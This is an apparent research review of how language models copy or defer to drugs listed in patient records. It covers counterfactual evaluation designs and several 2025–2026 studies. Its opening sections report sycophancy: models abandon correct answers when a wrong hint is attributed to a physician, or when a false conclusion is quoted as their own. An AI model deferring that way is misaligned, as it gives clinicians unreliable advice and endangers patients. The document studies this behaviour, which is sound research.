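*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) looked for this effect inside three small open models. The researchers added a wrong hint to medical exam questions that the models had answered correctly. When the hint was attributed to a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

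In Gemma-2-9B, the physician's hint overtook the correct answer at layer 28. After that point, a simple classifier trained to read the correct answer from the model's internal state was right about 5% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the correct answer. But the classifier may have learned to read whichever answer the model was about to give, in which case it would fail once the model changed its answer.

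One of their examples supports this simpler reading. Gemma-2-9B was asked to reason step by step about a diabetic emergency. It correctly concluded that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, but still chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high.

The researchers also looked for a general "trust this person" signal that they could add to the model's internal state. Adding the change that the hint had caused on a particular question reproduced 63% to 82% of the switches, but adding the average change across questions had almost no effect. In entrainment, by contrast, switching off one shared set of attention heads weakened copying across many kinds of fact. Deference may therefore be harder to remove by switching off attention heads.

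In a prescribing example from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one AI agent proposed treating severe pneumonia with ciprofloxacin alone, and two others reviewed the plan. The reviewers rejected it when the prompt gave the first agent no special status, but accepted it when the prompt introduced that agent as an authority.

All these tests used someone's opinion about the current case, so they are closer to tests of sycophancy than of copying. Models may also treat the past decisions in a medication list as opinions, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

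### Cancer drugs that should not work

A prompt can also sway a model by presenting a conclusion as the model's own. Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) found this in *From Mutation to Medication*, which tested whether models recommend cancer drugs for tumours whose mutations make them resistant to those drugs. They tested ten models between August and October 2026 on 1,464 such cases from five expert-curated databases, though only some of the models were given every case.

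Each prompt described a 62-year-old with metastatic cancer, named the mutation and said that a tumour board (specialists who plan cancer treatment) was considering a particular drug. The model could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, find the evidence insufficient or advise against it. Ashrafi and Daneshjou counted the first two answers as endorsements.

In the main set of 312 resistance cases, endorsement rates ranged from 21.8%, for o4-mini and GPT-5, to 81.4%, for Qwen2.5-7B. These rates mean little unless compared with rates in the 418 cases where the mutation makes a tumour sensitive to treatment. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 82.3% of drugs in those sensitivity cases, so it was endorsing most drugs whatever the mutation's effect. Claude Opus 5 endorsed 23.7% of drugs in the resistance cases and 70.1% in the sensitivity cases, which shows that it usually took the mutation into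 account.

The researchers then asked seven of the models, in a separate prompt, whether each mutation was associated with resistance to the drug. When a model answered yes, they asked for a recommendation again and quoted a conclusion it had supposedly reached earlier. The table shows how often the models endorsed the drug.

| Model | No conclusion quoted | Its real conclusion: resistant | False conclusion: not resistant |
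|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.6% | 2.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.6% | 2.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 0.4% | 47.8% |

The two quoted conclusions use nearly the same words and the prompts mention the drug equally often, so repetition of its name cannot explain the difference. The prompt's closing instruction to consider the evidence for the specific mutation cannot explain it either, because that instruction alone lowered endorsement by an average of only 0.9 points. Endorsement changed much less for Claude Opus 5 and o4-mini than for most of the other models, and the increase for Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance.

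This is strong evidence that models follow conclusions placed in the prompt, but weaker evidence that they defer to clinicians. The models may have been staying consistent with what looked like their own earlier answer. Ashrafi and Daneshjou did not test a version that attributed the conclusion to someone else, such as the patient's oncologist.

No doctors answered the questions, so there is no human error rate for comparison. The databases also often disagree about which mutations cause resistance. In the 41 main cases where a second database independently confirmed the resistance, four models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each endorsed the drug in no more than 2.4% of them. Some of the apparent failures may therefore reflect uncertain evidence.

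The cases omit earlier treatment, so the models had no medication list to copy. This is the most important limit on what the paper can show about copying. In practice, a resistance mutation can emerge during treatment, so a patient's list may include the drug that has stopped working. One of the paper's examples is the mutation ABL1 T315I, which makes imatinib ineffective. Presenting the case of a patient with that mutation both with and without imatinib on the medication list would test copying directly.

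### Separating deference from repetition

Evidence from medical records suggests that models do more than repeat the drug names they contain. In 137 questions from RxEval, Gemini-3-Flash or Gemini-2.5-Flash chose a drug that the record listed as an allergy. When Chen and colleagues reran these questions with the allergy list repeated at the end of the prompt, the models avoided the allergy drugs in 117 of them. If the models were simply repeating names, the extra mention just before the answer should have made them more likely to choose those drugs. Because the test included only failures, some answers might have changed on a second run even with the same prompt, but probably not 85% of them.

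*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested how models summarise clinical notes to which unconfirmed diagnoses have been added. The models included some of these diagnoses in their summaries, but almost always as possibilities. They presented a diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This suggests that models can repeat an item from the record without losing its status, at least when summarising. To use a medication list properly, they would need to do the same for drugs marked "stopped" or "did not work".

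Changing the status of a listed drug is a good way to separate deference from repetition, because the two explanations then predict opposite results. In the table, "more likely" and "less likely" mean relative to a record that never mentions the drug.

| Entry in the man's record | Right decision | If the model defers | If it repeats names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioglitazone, current | Stop | More likely | More likely |
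| Pioglitazone, stopped | Do not restart | Less likely | More likely |
| Sitagliptin, tried without effect | Usually avoid | Less likely | More likely |
| Metformin, stopped during an infection that has cleared | Restart | Less likely | More likely |
| "His wife takes pioglitazone" | Do not start | No change | More likely |

Sitagliptin, a DPP-4 inhibitor, could replace pioglitazone. The second row should give no reason for stopping pioglitazone. An entry such as "stopped because of heart failure" would point to the danger, and the model might then avoid the drug for medical reasons.

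The metformin entry also distinguishes deference from good judgement. A model that defers to the decision to stop metformin would leave it off the list, even though the reason for stopping has passed. A model that weighs the facts would recommend restarting it because the man still has diabetes and his kidneys work well. A model that just repeats drug names from the record would also recommend it, but for the wrong reason.

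A model might recommend a listed drug both because it defers to the prescriber and because it repeats a name it has seen, so the size of each effect matters. Suppose that listing pioglitazone as the patient's current drug raises the share of answers recommending it by 30 percentage points, while mentioning that his wife takes it raises the share by 5. Repeating the name would then account for roughly a sixth of the effect. The other 25 points could come from deference, or from evidence that he has tolerated the drug. Changing only the prescriber, from a student to a specialist, would help separate these two explanations, because his tolerance of the drug does not depend on who prescribed it.

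## How can an evaluator tell copying from sound continuation?

An evaluator can tell copying from sound continuation by giving a model the same case twice, once with a drug on the medication list and once without it. The evaluator needs to do this for patients who should take the drug and for patients who should not. If listing the drug makes the model more likely to recommend it for patients it would harm, the model is probably copying. No published study appears to have used this test on medication lists. The evidence here comes from tests that changed other clinical details, and the figures in worked examples are invented.

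### Why overlap is not enough

The simplest measure is the overlap between the model's answer and the medication list, but the right amount of overlap depends on the patient. The 68-year-old man with heart failure has three drugs on his list and should keep only metformin and start four heart drugs. The list and the correct answer share one of the seven drugs they contain between them, which gives a Jaccard score of 0.14. A model that keeps all three listed drugs and starts two new ones scores 0.60. If a year later he is taking metformin and the four heart drugs and still needs them all, the correct answer repeats the whole list and scores 1.00. A score of 0.60 is therefore too high at the first visit but too low a year later.

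A high overlap can also come from a system's instructions, such as Huh and colleagues' rule that PACE-RAG keep every active drug.

Comparing the answer with expert advice isn't enough to tell copying from sound continuation, because a model can match the experts without using the patient's details. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on the records of 224 cancer cases. One score measured agreement with treatments chosen by a panel of cancer specialists. The other measured whether the recommendations changed correctly after an edit to the record, such as switching a tumour marker from positive to negative.

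GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied on agreement with the specialists, at 0.575, but scored 0.309 and 0.394 on response to edits. GPT-5 had the highest agreement, at 0.610, but ranked fourth of the six models on response to edits. Six models are too few to show that the two rankings really differ, but the tie shows why an evaluator needs both scores.

### The copying effect

For a drug *d*, the copying effect is the difference between two probabilities:

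copying effect = P(model recommends *d* | *d* listed) − P(model recommends *d* | *d* removed)

The evaluator calculates this difference separately for patients for whom *d* is right and those for whom it is wrong. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) uses the same subtraction for diagnosis, removing one symptom at a time from a patient's story and measuring how far the probability of the correct disease falls.

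Suppose 100 patients with heart failure all have ibuprofen on their lists, and ibuprofen is wrong for every one of them. A model recommends it in 40 cases when it is on the list and in 12 when the evaluator removes it. The copying effect is 40% − 12%, or 28 percentage points. Because each patient appears in both versions, the evaluator can also see what happened case by case:

| With ibuprofen listed | With ibuprofen removed | Cases | Likely reading |
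|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends it | Does not | 30 | The list caused the mistake |
| Recommends it | Recommends it | 10 | The model missed the danger either way |
| Does not | Recommends it | 2 | Chance, or the list helped |
| Does not | Does not | 58 | Correct both times |

An ordinary error count would show 40 mistakes. The comparison suggests that about 28 of them depend on the list and the rest would probably have happened anyway. The effect is therefore an estimate of the copying rate. With 100 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 38 points, so an evaluator using a small test could easily misjudge the difference between two models.

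Now suppose ibuprofen is suitable for another 100 patients. The model recommends it for 85 of them when it is listed and 55 when it is not, an effect of 30 points. This is worrying only because the effect is almost as large among patients who should not take ibuprofen. A listing is evidence that a drug suits the patient, so a model that continued drugs for sound reasons could also show a 30-point effect among patients who should take ibuprofen, but its effect would be close to zero among those who should not.

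### What disappears along with the drug

The main flaw in this test, as in the LAMO ablation, is that removing a drug also removes evidence about the patient. If ibuprofen is the only sign in the record that a man has a painful knee, removing it leaves the model no reason to recommend any painkiller. When the drug is listed, the model might infer the pain, choose a common treatment for it and overlook the heart failure. The 28 points would include this dangerous mistake even though it isn't copying.

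Removing the drug from the record also hides that the patient has tolerated it, and perhaps that it worked. For a patient who should stay on the drug, a good model should be less confident in recommending it without that information. A large effect of removal among these patients may therefore reflect sound continuation rather than copying.

In diagnosis, removing the same type of finding from a case can help a model or hurt it. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removed skin findings from several cases and rescored the possible diagnoses. In a hernia case and an influenza case, the target diagnosis then scored higher relative to the alternatives, which suggests that the skin findings had misled the model. In a case of lupus, a disease that often causes rashes, the target's relative score fell because the edit had removed useful evidence.

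Copying is harder to tell from sound continuation when records are long. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* reports that retraining EviDrug without patients' histories lowered F1 on MIMIC-IV by 0.034 for patients with one or two earlier hospital stays and by 0.066 for those with six or more. A long history contains more evidence about the patient but also more drugs to repeat, so the larger drop could come from either or both.

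Deleting a drug's name from the record can also leave clues to what it was. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of whether models' explanations match the real causes of their answers, notes that a model may infer a deleted fact from related ones. If the evaluator deletes "pioglitazone" but leaves a note about ankle swelling "since starting the glitazone", the model can still work out what the man takes. According to the study, replacing the drug with another is less vulnerable to this problem, because the model can use the new value instead of guessing the missing one.

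### Better comparisons

One remedy is to swap the drug for an equivalent. Naproxen, like ibuprofen, is an NSAID that people take for joint pain and should avoid in heart failure. A list with naproxen in place of ibuprofen still reveals that the patient has pain and takes this kind of drug. Another remedy is to remove the drug but write the lost information into the notes, for example "knee pain; has tolerated anti-inflammatory tablets". The invented results below apply both remedies to the 100 patients for whom ibuprofen is wrong:

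| Version of the record | Recommends ibuprofen | Recommends any NSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen listed | 40 | 43 |
| Naproxen listed instead | 9 | 41 |
| No NSAID listed, but notes mention pain and tolerance | 20 | 25 |
| No NSAID listed, and no mention of either | 12 | 15 |

Restoring the information about pain and tolerance raises ibuprofen recommendations from 12 to 20. That information therefore accounts for 8 of the 28 points, and the remaining 20 points are better evidence of copying. Some of that remainder may come from deference to whoever prescribed the drug, but deference still counts as copying when the clinical facts rule the drug out.

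The swap shows that this model recommends whichever NSAID is listed. Ibuprofen recommendations fall from 40 to 9, so an evaluator who counted only the word "ibuprofen" would think the second version much safer, even though almost as many patients would receive a harmful drug.

Swaps are harder to interpret when both drugs are suitable. If a patient is doing well on ramipril, a doctor would normally continue it instead of choosing lisinopril, another ACE inhibitor. In that case, a model that recommends whichever of the two is listed is correct.

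A third version marks the drug as stopped, to test whether the model is repeating the drug's name or deferring to the prescriber. But stopping a drug is also evidence against it, since it may have failed or caused harm. In a related edit, Turk inserted a statement that a patient's cancer had progressed on an earlier treatment. Across 269 such edits, the six models scored between 0.58 and 0.87 out of 1 for changing their recommendations as expected. They handled these edits better than changes to tumour markers or surgical history. But the inserted text gave a medical reason to avoid the treatment, so the word "stopped" alone might have had less effect.

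An evaluator can move the medication list within the prompt without changing any facts about the patient. If a model recommends pioglitazone more often when the list is at the end than when it is at the beginning, layout has influenced the recommendation. Chen and colleagues found that repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected most of the allergy mistakes they retested. Because they repeated the list instead of moving it, position and repetition could both have contributed. Moving the list tests sensitivity to layout, not the total amount of copying, so a model that copies equally from every position would pass.

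The evaluator can also keep the drug list the same and change the fact that determines whether the drug is appropriate. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* does this with 89 linked pairs of questions, and gives credit only if a model answers both correctly. A model that gives the same answer to both questions gets at most one right, so it receives no credit for the pair. The 28 models tested got an average of 20.0% of pairs right, and the best, Gemini-3.1-Pro, got 48.3%.

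Those pairs contain no medication lists, but an evaluator could vary the list as well as the patient's details. The "right" and "wrong" groups would then contain the same patients, which would remove one source of doubt from the comparison.

The study also shows why a model's explanation is a poor substitute for such a test. When models wrongly answered questions where a safety warning no longer applied, they mentioned the changed patient detail in 85.6% of those answers but kept the same drug selection in 69.8%.

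### When the edit itself is faulty

Before running any model, Turk set rules for which records qualified for each edit, what text to change, how the recommendations should change and how to score the answers. An answer scored 1 if its recommendations changed correctly, 0.5 if it acknowledged the edit but kept the same recommendations, and 0 if nothing changed. Setting these rules in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing edits that make a model look good or bad.

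A program made the edits by searching for text to change in records with a median length of about 80,000 characters. Of 862 planned edits, 73 changed nothing, and Turk discarded them. Others changed one part of a record but left contradictory information elsewhere, such as a note describing the patient as "post-op" after the program had deleted the operation.

Some edits made the patient's record medically incoherent. All six models scored 0.17 or lower when Turk changed the surgical history, but when three medical professionals reviewed 49 of these results, at least one reviewer judged the edited case incoherent in 29. In some, the program had added surgery intended to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that kept its original advice because of such a contradiction scored zero. Scores were also low in the other 20 results, although that is a small sample and some of those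 records could have contained leftover references to the original facts.

A medication test would face the same problems. Deleting pioglitazone from the medication list doesn't hide it from the model if the last clinic letter also mentions it. The evaluator would need to search the record for brand names, drug classes, side effects and repeat prescriptions, then have a clinician read the edited version.

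*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets a useful limit on the size of an edit by requiring the change to be plausible and limited in scope. In one example, the patient's weight changes from 50 kg to 100 kg in a question about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner dosed by weight. The study also counts an edit as valid only if the answer changes to a chosen target. That suits a test of whether models can write edits that change the answer. In a copying test, the same rule would exclude every edit that failed to change the recommendation, so all the remaining edits would be ones that changed it.

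An evaluator can check whether edited records look real by mixing them with originals and asking judges to tell them apart. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 50 original and 50 edited samples. LLM judges were right between 50% and 61% of the time, close to guessing. But a record can look real without making medical sense, as Turk's reviewers found, so this check cannot replace a clinician's review.

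### Separating accuracy from stability

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different recommendations for no medical reason. An evaluator can run each version of the prompt 20 times to measure how often the model recommends the drug. If it recommends ibuprofen in 11 of 20 runs with the drug listed and 9 of 20 without it, the difference is probably due to chance.

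Random noise flips answers in both directions, so it tends to cancel out in the overall copying effect. It does affect the case-by-case table, where a few of the 30 apparent copying errors may be due to chance. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a split as uneven as 30 to 2.

Repeated runs do not show whether any small edit would have had the same effect as removing the drug. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that changing a detail also changes the wording around it, so the effect of an edit should exceed that of harmless rewording. For a medication list, the evaluator could remove an irrelevant entry, such as an eye drop, or rewrite "ibuprofen 400 mg three times daily" as "three times a day, ibuprofen 400 mg". If these edits changed ibuprofen recommendations by 5 points, a 6-point change from removing ibuprofen would be weak evidence that the model relied on that entry.

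*SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, August 2026) shows how to report accuracy and stability separately. "SDoH" stands for social determinants of health, such as income and access to care. The study used 300 multiple-choice medical cases from a public dataset, each in three versions with different patient voices. A patient might sound formal or unsure, or mention money problems, but the answer options and the correct answer stayed the same.

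The researchers tested three small open models from the Qwen2.5 family with three kinds of prompt, which produced 8,100 answers. They had the models always pick the most likely token, which largely removes random variation. Besides overall accuracy, they measured how often a model gave the same answer to all three versions, how often it got all three right, and how often it got some right and others wrong. These are the results with the plainest prompt:

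| Outcome | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions right | 19.67% | 27.33% | 40.33% |
| Some right, some wrong | 36.67% | 42.33% | 32.00% |
| Same wrong answer each time | 27.33% | 18.00% | 17.00% |
| Different wrong answers | 16.33% | 12.33% | 10.67% |
| Overall accuracy | 38.44% | 48.78% | 56.33% |

The 3B model was about 10 points more accurate than the 1.5B model, but no more stable. It gave the same answer to all three versions in 45.33% of cases, compared with 47.00% for the smaller model. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would miss this lack of improvement in stability, and one who measured only stability would be misled, since more than half of the 1.5B model's consistent answers were wrong.

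The same breakdown works well for drugs that a patient should not take. The correct decision is to leave the drug out, whether or not it is listed. If a model recommends ibuprofen to such a patient in both versions, its answer is stable but wrong, probably because it lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to detect the danger. A model that recommends ibuprofen only when it is listed has enough knowledge to avoid the mistake but fails to apply it in that case.

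This reasoning does not hold if the list entry contains the reason to avoid the drug. If the only evidence that sitagliptin failed is an entry marked "no effect", deleting the entry may make sitagliptin a reasonable choice. The evaluator should leave such cases out or move the reason to another part of the record.

Choudhury and Saha relied on the dataset's fixed answers and did not ask doctors to confirm that the three versions were medically equivalent. A patient who describes a long delay in getting care, for example, might need a different next step. Their study also did not include rewordings that kept the original voice, so it is unclear how much of the instability came from the patient's voice rather than from rewording in general.

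### Scoring starts, stops and changes

Even a well-designed copying test covers only drugs on the list. A model could avoid copying altogether by never recommending a listed drug, so the evaluator also needs to know whether it keeps useful drugs and starts missing ones. Separate scores show this. If the man with heart failure gets the answer that keeps his three old drugs and adds ramipril and bisoprolol, the scores are:

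| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Listed drugs to keep | 1 of 1 |
| Listed drugs to stop | 0 of 2 |
| New starts | 2 of 4 |
| All drugs together (F1) | 0.60 |

The combined score doesn't show that the model failed to stop either harmful drug. Changes to a drug the patient keeps also need a separate score. If the man takes standard metformin and should switch to the modified-release form, a program that compares only names would count "metformin" as correct whether or not the model recommended the switch. It would also fail to detect whether the model lowered a dose that should fall as kidney function declines.

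Yang and colleagues, who count errors in additions and removals separately, also tested MICRON on a private set of American outpatient records. MICRON had the best Jaccard score, 0.363 compared with 0.332 for RETAIN, but RETAIN made fewer removal errors, with 0.93 per visit compared with 1.21 for MICRON.

Their definition of an addition compares the doctor's new prescription with the list the model predicted at the previous visit, not with the drugs the patient was really taking. If the model wrongly dropped metformin last time, metformin counts as a needed addition this time. A copying test should compare each answer with the patient's real drug list, so that earlier mistakes do not change what counts as a start or a stop.

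EviDrug's separate scores avoid this problem because they use the real record. But their "continued" group includes both drugs restarted after years and drugs renewed from last month's prescription.

### What RxEval measures

RxEval, Chen and colleagues' test of single prescribing decisions, gives a model less credit for repeating drugs already in the record than most prescribing tests do. Its 1,547 questions cover 584 patients and 969 drugs. On average, a question has about seven options, two of them correct, and the model isn't told how many to pick.

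The researchers began with 11,257 moments at which doctors had ordered drugs, and used GPT-5 models to select and build the questions. An LLM sorted each order into one of three groups: new decisions prompted by something in hospital, home drugs that doctors continued, and routine orders such as vaccines. A moment qualified only if it included at least one new decision, but a continued home drug can remain among the correct answers if doctors ordered it alongside a new one.

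A model that repeated earlier orders would usually score low, because sets of drugs ordered at different moments of one stay have an average Jaccard score of only 0.054. The average is about 0.5 for the full prescriptions of consecutive visits.

To create wrong options, an LLM first wrote out the reasoning behind a correct drug, and another LLM call checked that reasoning against the record. The first LLM then ignored or altered one step and chose a drug to fit the altered reasoning. In one example, a scan shows pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic. The patient's penicillin allergy rules out related drugs and kidney disease affects the dose, which leads to levofloxacin. Without the allergy, amoxicillin-clavulanate would be a natural choice, so it became a wrong option.

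A further check rejected wrong options that the record did not clearly rule out, as well as those that were too easy to dismiss. Nitrofurantoin, for instance, would be too easy because it doesn't treat pneumonia in anyone. One physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and 3.2% debatable. This result is encouraging, but the review covered only about 1% of the wrong options.

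The 16 models' F1 scores ranged from 45.18 to 77.10 on a scale of 0 to 100. The table includes a selection of them:

| Model | F1 | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.10 | 46.10% | 76.50 | 84.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.90 | 47.90% | 79.20 | 70.30 |
| GPT-5 | 71.80 | 48.70% | 80.40 | 69.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.70 | 40.00% | 74.20 | 75.30 |
| GPT-4o | 58.90 | 21.70% | 57.90 | 68.30 |
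| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.18 | 1.36% | 36.72 | 71.48 |
| Random choice | 31.26 | 1.08% | 26.66 | 50.00 |

An exact match means choosing every correct drug and no wrong ones. In the paper's full results, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the 46.10% that the abstract gives as the best result. That figure is the exact-match score of the model with the highest F1. The published scores only cover models up to early 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.

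Several of the errors that Chen and colleagues examined can be explained without copying. Some were oversights, as when GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood glucose was already high. Others were failures of reasoning. GPT-5.4 did not infer from a blood test that a patient's kidneys were working poorly, and chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys remove. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose labetalol for high blood pressure that was caused by alcohol withdrawal.

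The researchers also tested GPT-5-Mini without the patient profile, which includes home drugs, allergies and medical history, and its F1 fell from 71.3 to 62.9. Because they removed the whole profile at once, the drop does not show how much the model relied on the medication list.

### Using RxEval to look for copying

RxEval's multiple-choice format can show whether a model selects a drug the patient took at home that is now wrong. A synthetic example in the paper describes a 68-year-old man in hospital with pneumonia and worsening kidney function. Four of the nine options are drugs he took at home. Allopurinol and amlodipine are correct, while metformin and warfarin, which doctors stopped on admission, are wrong. A model that selected only the four home drugs would score an F1 of 50, well above the average for random choice, because it would get two of the four correct answers.

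If a model selects metformin, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may have copied the drug from the home medication list or overlooked the kidney results. Chen and colleagues do not report separate scores for home drugs and other options, so their results cannot show which kind of wrong option models are more likely to choose.

The multiple-choice format also limits what a counterfactual version could show. Even if an evaluator deleted metformin from the home medication list, it would still appear among the answer options. The test would measure how listing a drug in the record affects the model's answer when that drug is already an option, and this effect may be smaller than the effect on a free answer. The test also can't show whether the model would have suggested metformin unprompted, or left out a useful drug that was not among the options.

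Free answers are harder to mark because, as Chen and colleagues point out, several treatments may be acceptable and the same drug can go by many names. As a compromise, an evaluator could use multiple-choice questions for the large comparison and have clinicians mark free answers for a smaller sample.

For the pneumonia case, the evaluator would write two new versions of the question. The first would remove metformin from the home list and from the later entry recording that doctors stopped it, but keep the diabetes diagnosis and kidney results. The second would remove only the stop entry. Comparing the model's answers to these versions would show whether the home list makes it more likely to choose metformin when the stop isn't recorded. Comparing the second version with the original question, which has both entries, would show how much recording the stop helps.

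## Do models notice when a listed drug should be stopped, and what harm follows if they do not?

Models often detect a problem with a patient's drugs but are much less reliable at deciding which drug to stop and how. In a test on real NHS records, a model from 2025 flagged every patient who had a prescribing problem but gave a fully correct answer for only about a third of them. It kept some drugs it should have questioned and stopped others that the patient needed.

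Most of the evidence comes from clinicians who graded models' advice. Their grades show what the models got wrong, but not whether the medication list caused the errors, because none of these studies changed the list to see whether the advice changed. In most of the studies, nobody acted on the advice, so the harm figures are estimates of what would have happened if someone had.

### A test on NHS records

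In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a model review the drugs of general-practice patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. Seugling (2026) reports in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, that the journal *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study. The figures below come from the December 2025 version.

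The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It received each patient's coded history in date order, but had no clinical notes or drug reference book. It had to list the problems that needed action and propose a specific action.

The researchers selected 300 adults. A hundred had triggered at least one of ten prescribing safety rules, such as the rule against giving NSAIDs to people with a peptic ulcer. Another hundred had triggered none but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of drugs and recent contact with their doctors. The last hundred came from the wider group of patients who had triggered no rule, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers excluded 23 cases with poor data, leaving 277 patients. Many were complicated cases, so the results do not describe a typical doctor's patients.

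One clinician with expertise in medication safety then graded every answer and judged that 206 patients had a problem that needed action and 71 did not.

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Found every problem and proposed the right action | 71 |
| Found every problem, but the action was only partly right | 46 |
| Found every problem, but the action was wrong | 4 |
| Missed a problem or added a false one | 85 |
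| Correctly found no problem | 59 |
| Flagged a patient who had no problem | 12 |

The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem (100% sensitivity) and did not flag 59 of the 71 who had none (83.1% specificity). It got all the issues and actions right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), but 59 of those 130 needed no change. Among the 206 patients who did need a change, it got all the issues and actions right for 71 (34%).

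Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Stopping a contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier |
| Applying a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a very frail woman of 80 |
| Misunderstanding how UK care works | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril, which together made up one dose, as a duplicate |
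| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Describing Monomil XL, a heart drug, as an opioid |
| Making a change in an unsafe way | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. Most of the others came from applying the relevant medical knowledge badly to the patient. The prompt even included a note that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a drug to reach one dose.

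A clinician also rated how much harm each piece of faulty advice would cause if a doctor followed it without checking. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. One failure could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause death.

### Drugs wrongly kept and wrongly stopped

One patient, an 87-year-old man with dementia, had fallen several times and was receiving palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure. The model flagged a duplicate prescription for bisoprolol and an interaction that was contributing to his falls. It did not flag his simvastatin, although statins mainly prevent heart attacks and strokes over a period of years, or the possibility that the risks of his aspirin now outweighed its benefits. For an 84-year-old man in palliative care, the model recommended a lower dose of atorvastatin, another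 statin, when he could have stopped taking it.

These look like cases of copying, but applying the usual heart guidelines to everyone would also produce all three mistakes. The frail 80-year-old woman in the table had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier, and the model advised restarting all four. Her case suggests the second explanation because the model recommended a statin for a very frail patient even when the drug was no longer on her current list. Her old prescriptions were still in the record, however, so repetition of their names could have contributed.

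Normand and colleagues could have separated these explanations with a counterfactual test of a listed statin. They ran this kind of test for ethnicity, adding a line to each record that gave the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, and the average score barely changed.

In the failure that could have caused severe harm, the model wrongly advised stopping verapamil immediately for a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and heart failure. Verapamil can be dangerous in heart failure, but it was probably keeping her heart rate under control. The clinician wanted to find out why she was taking it, then discuss a safer alternative with a specialist.

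The prompt may have encouraged this answer. It included an example of good advice that began "Stop verapamil immediately", for a patient also taking a beta-blocker. The model gave almost the same advice for the 76-year-old, though for a different medical reason. Running her case again with another drug in the example would show whether the example's wording affected the answer. The prompt also ruled out cautious suggestions such as "consider reducing" a dose, and Normand and colleagues acknowledge that requiring decisive action may have made the model overconfident.

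In another case, the model noticed that a patient's blood pressure was too low but stopped the wrong drug. The patient had atrial fibrillation and heart failure and took four drugs that lower blood pressure. The model stopped nebivolol, a beta-blocker that was also controlling the patient's heart rate. Stopping amlodipine would have been safer.

The model did better when a listed drug broke a well-known rule. Normand and colleagues looked separately at 52 cases in which the clinician confirmed a problem flagged by a safety rule. The model identified the problem in 43 cases and proposed a suitable action in 40. Its best average score was for NSAIDs in patients with a peptic ulcer, although there were only nine such cases. Some of the other rules concerned missing blood tests or missing protective drugs, so the results don't only measure whether the model notices drugs that should be stopped.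 Still, they suggest that a model asked to look for problems would often catch an error as well known as pioglitazone in heart failure.

Fixed rules would also have been an imperfect guide, since the clinician disagreed with them in 22 of 73 cases, most often about missing liver tests, antipsychotics in dementia and beta-blockers in asthma.

### The model's influence on its grader

The "anchoring bias" analysed in the study is the clinician's, not the model's. The clinician graded each case with the model's answer on the screen, and so may have given that answer too much weight.

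To estimate the effect, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten more times on each patient. When it had flagged a patient the first time, it did so again in 96.4% of runs. When it had not, it again found nothing in only 62.9%. They applied these rates to the clinician's 206 patients with a problem and 71 without:

(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 = 87.8%

The clinician's verdicts should match a fresh run of the model about that often. They matched the answers on the screen 95.7% of the time, 7.9 percentage points more. A clinician who judged each patient independently should agree with the displayed answer about as often as with any other run, so the excess suggests that seeing the answer changed some verdicts. The researchers treat this excess as a minimum estimate.

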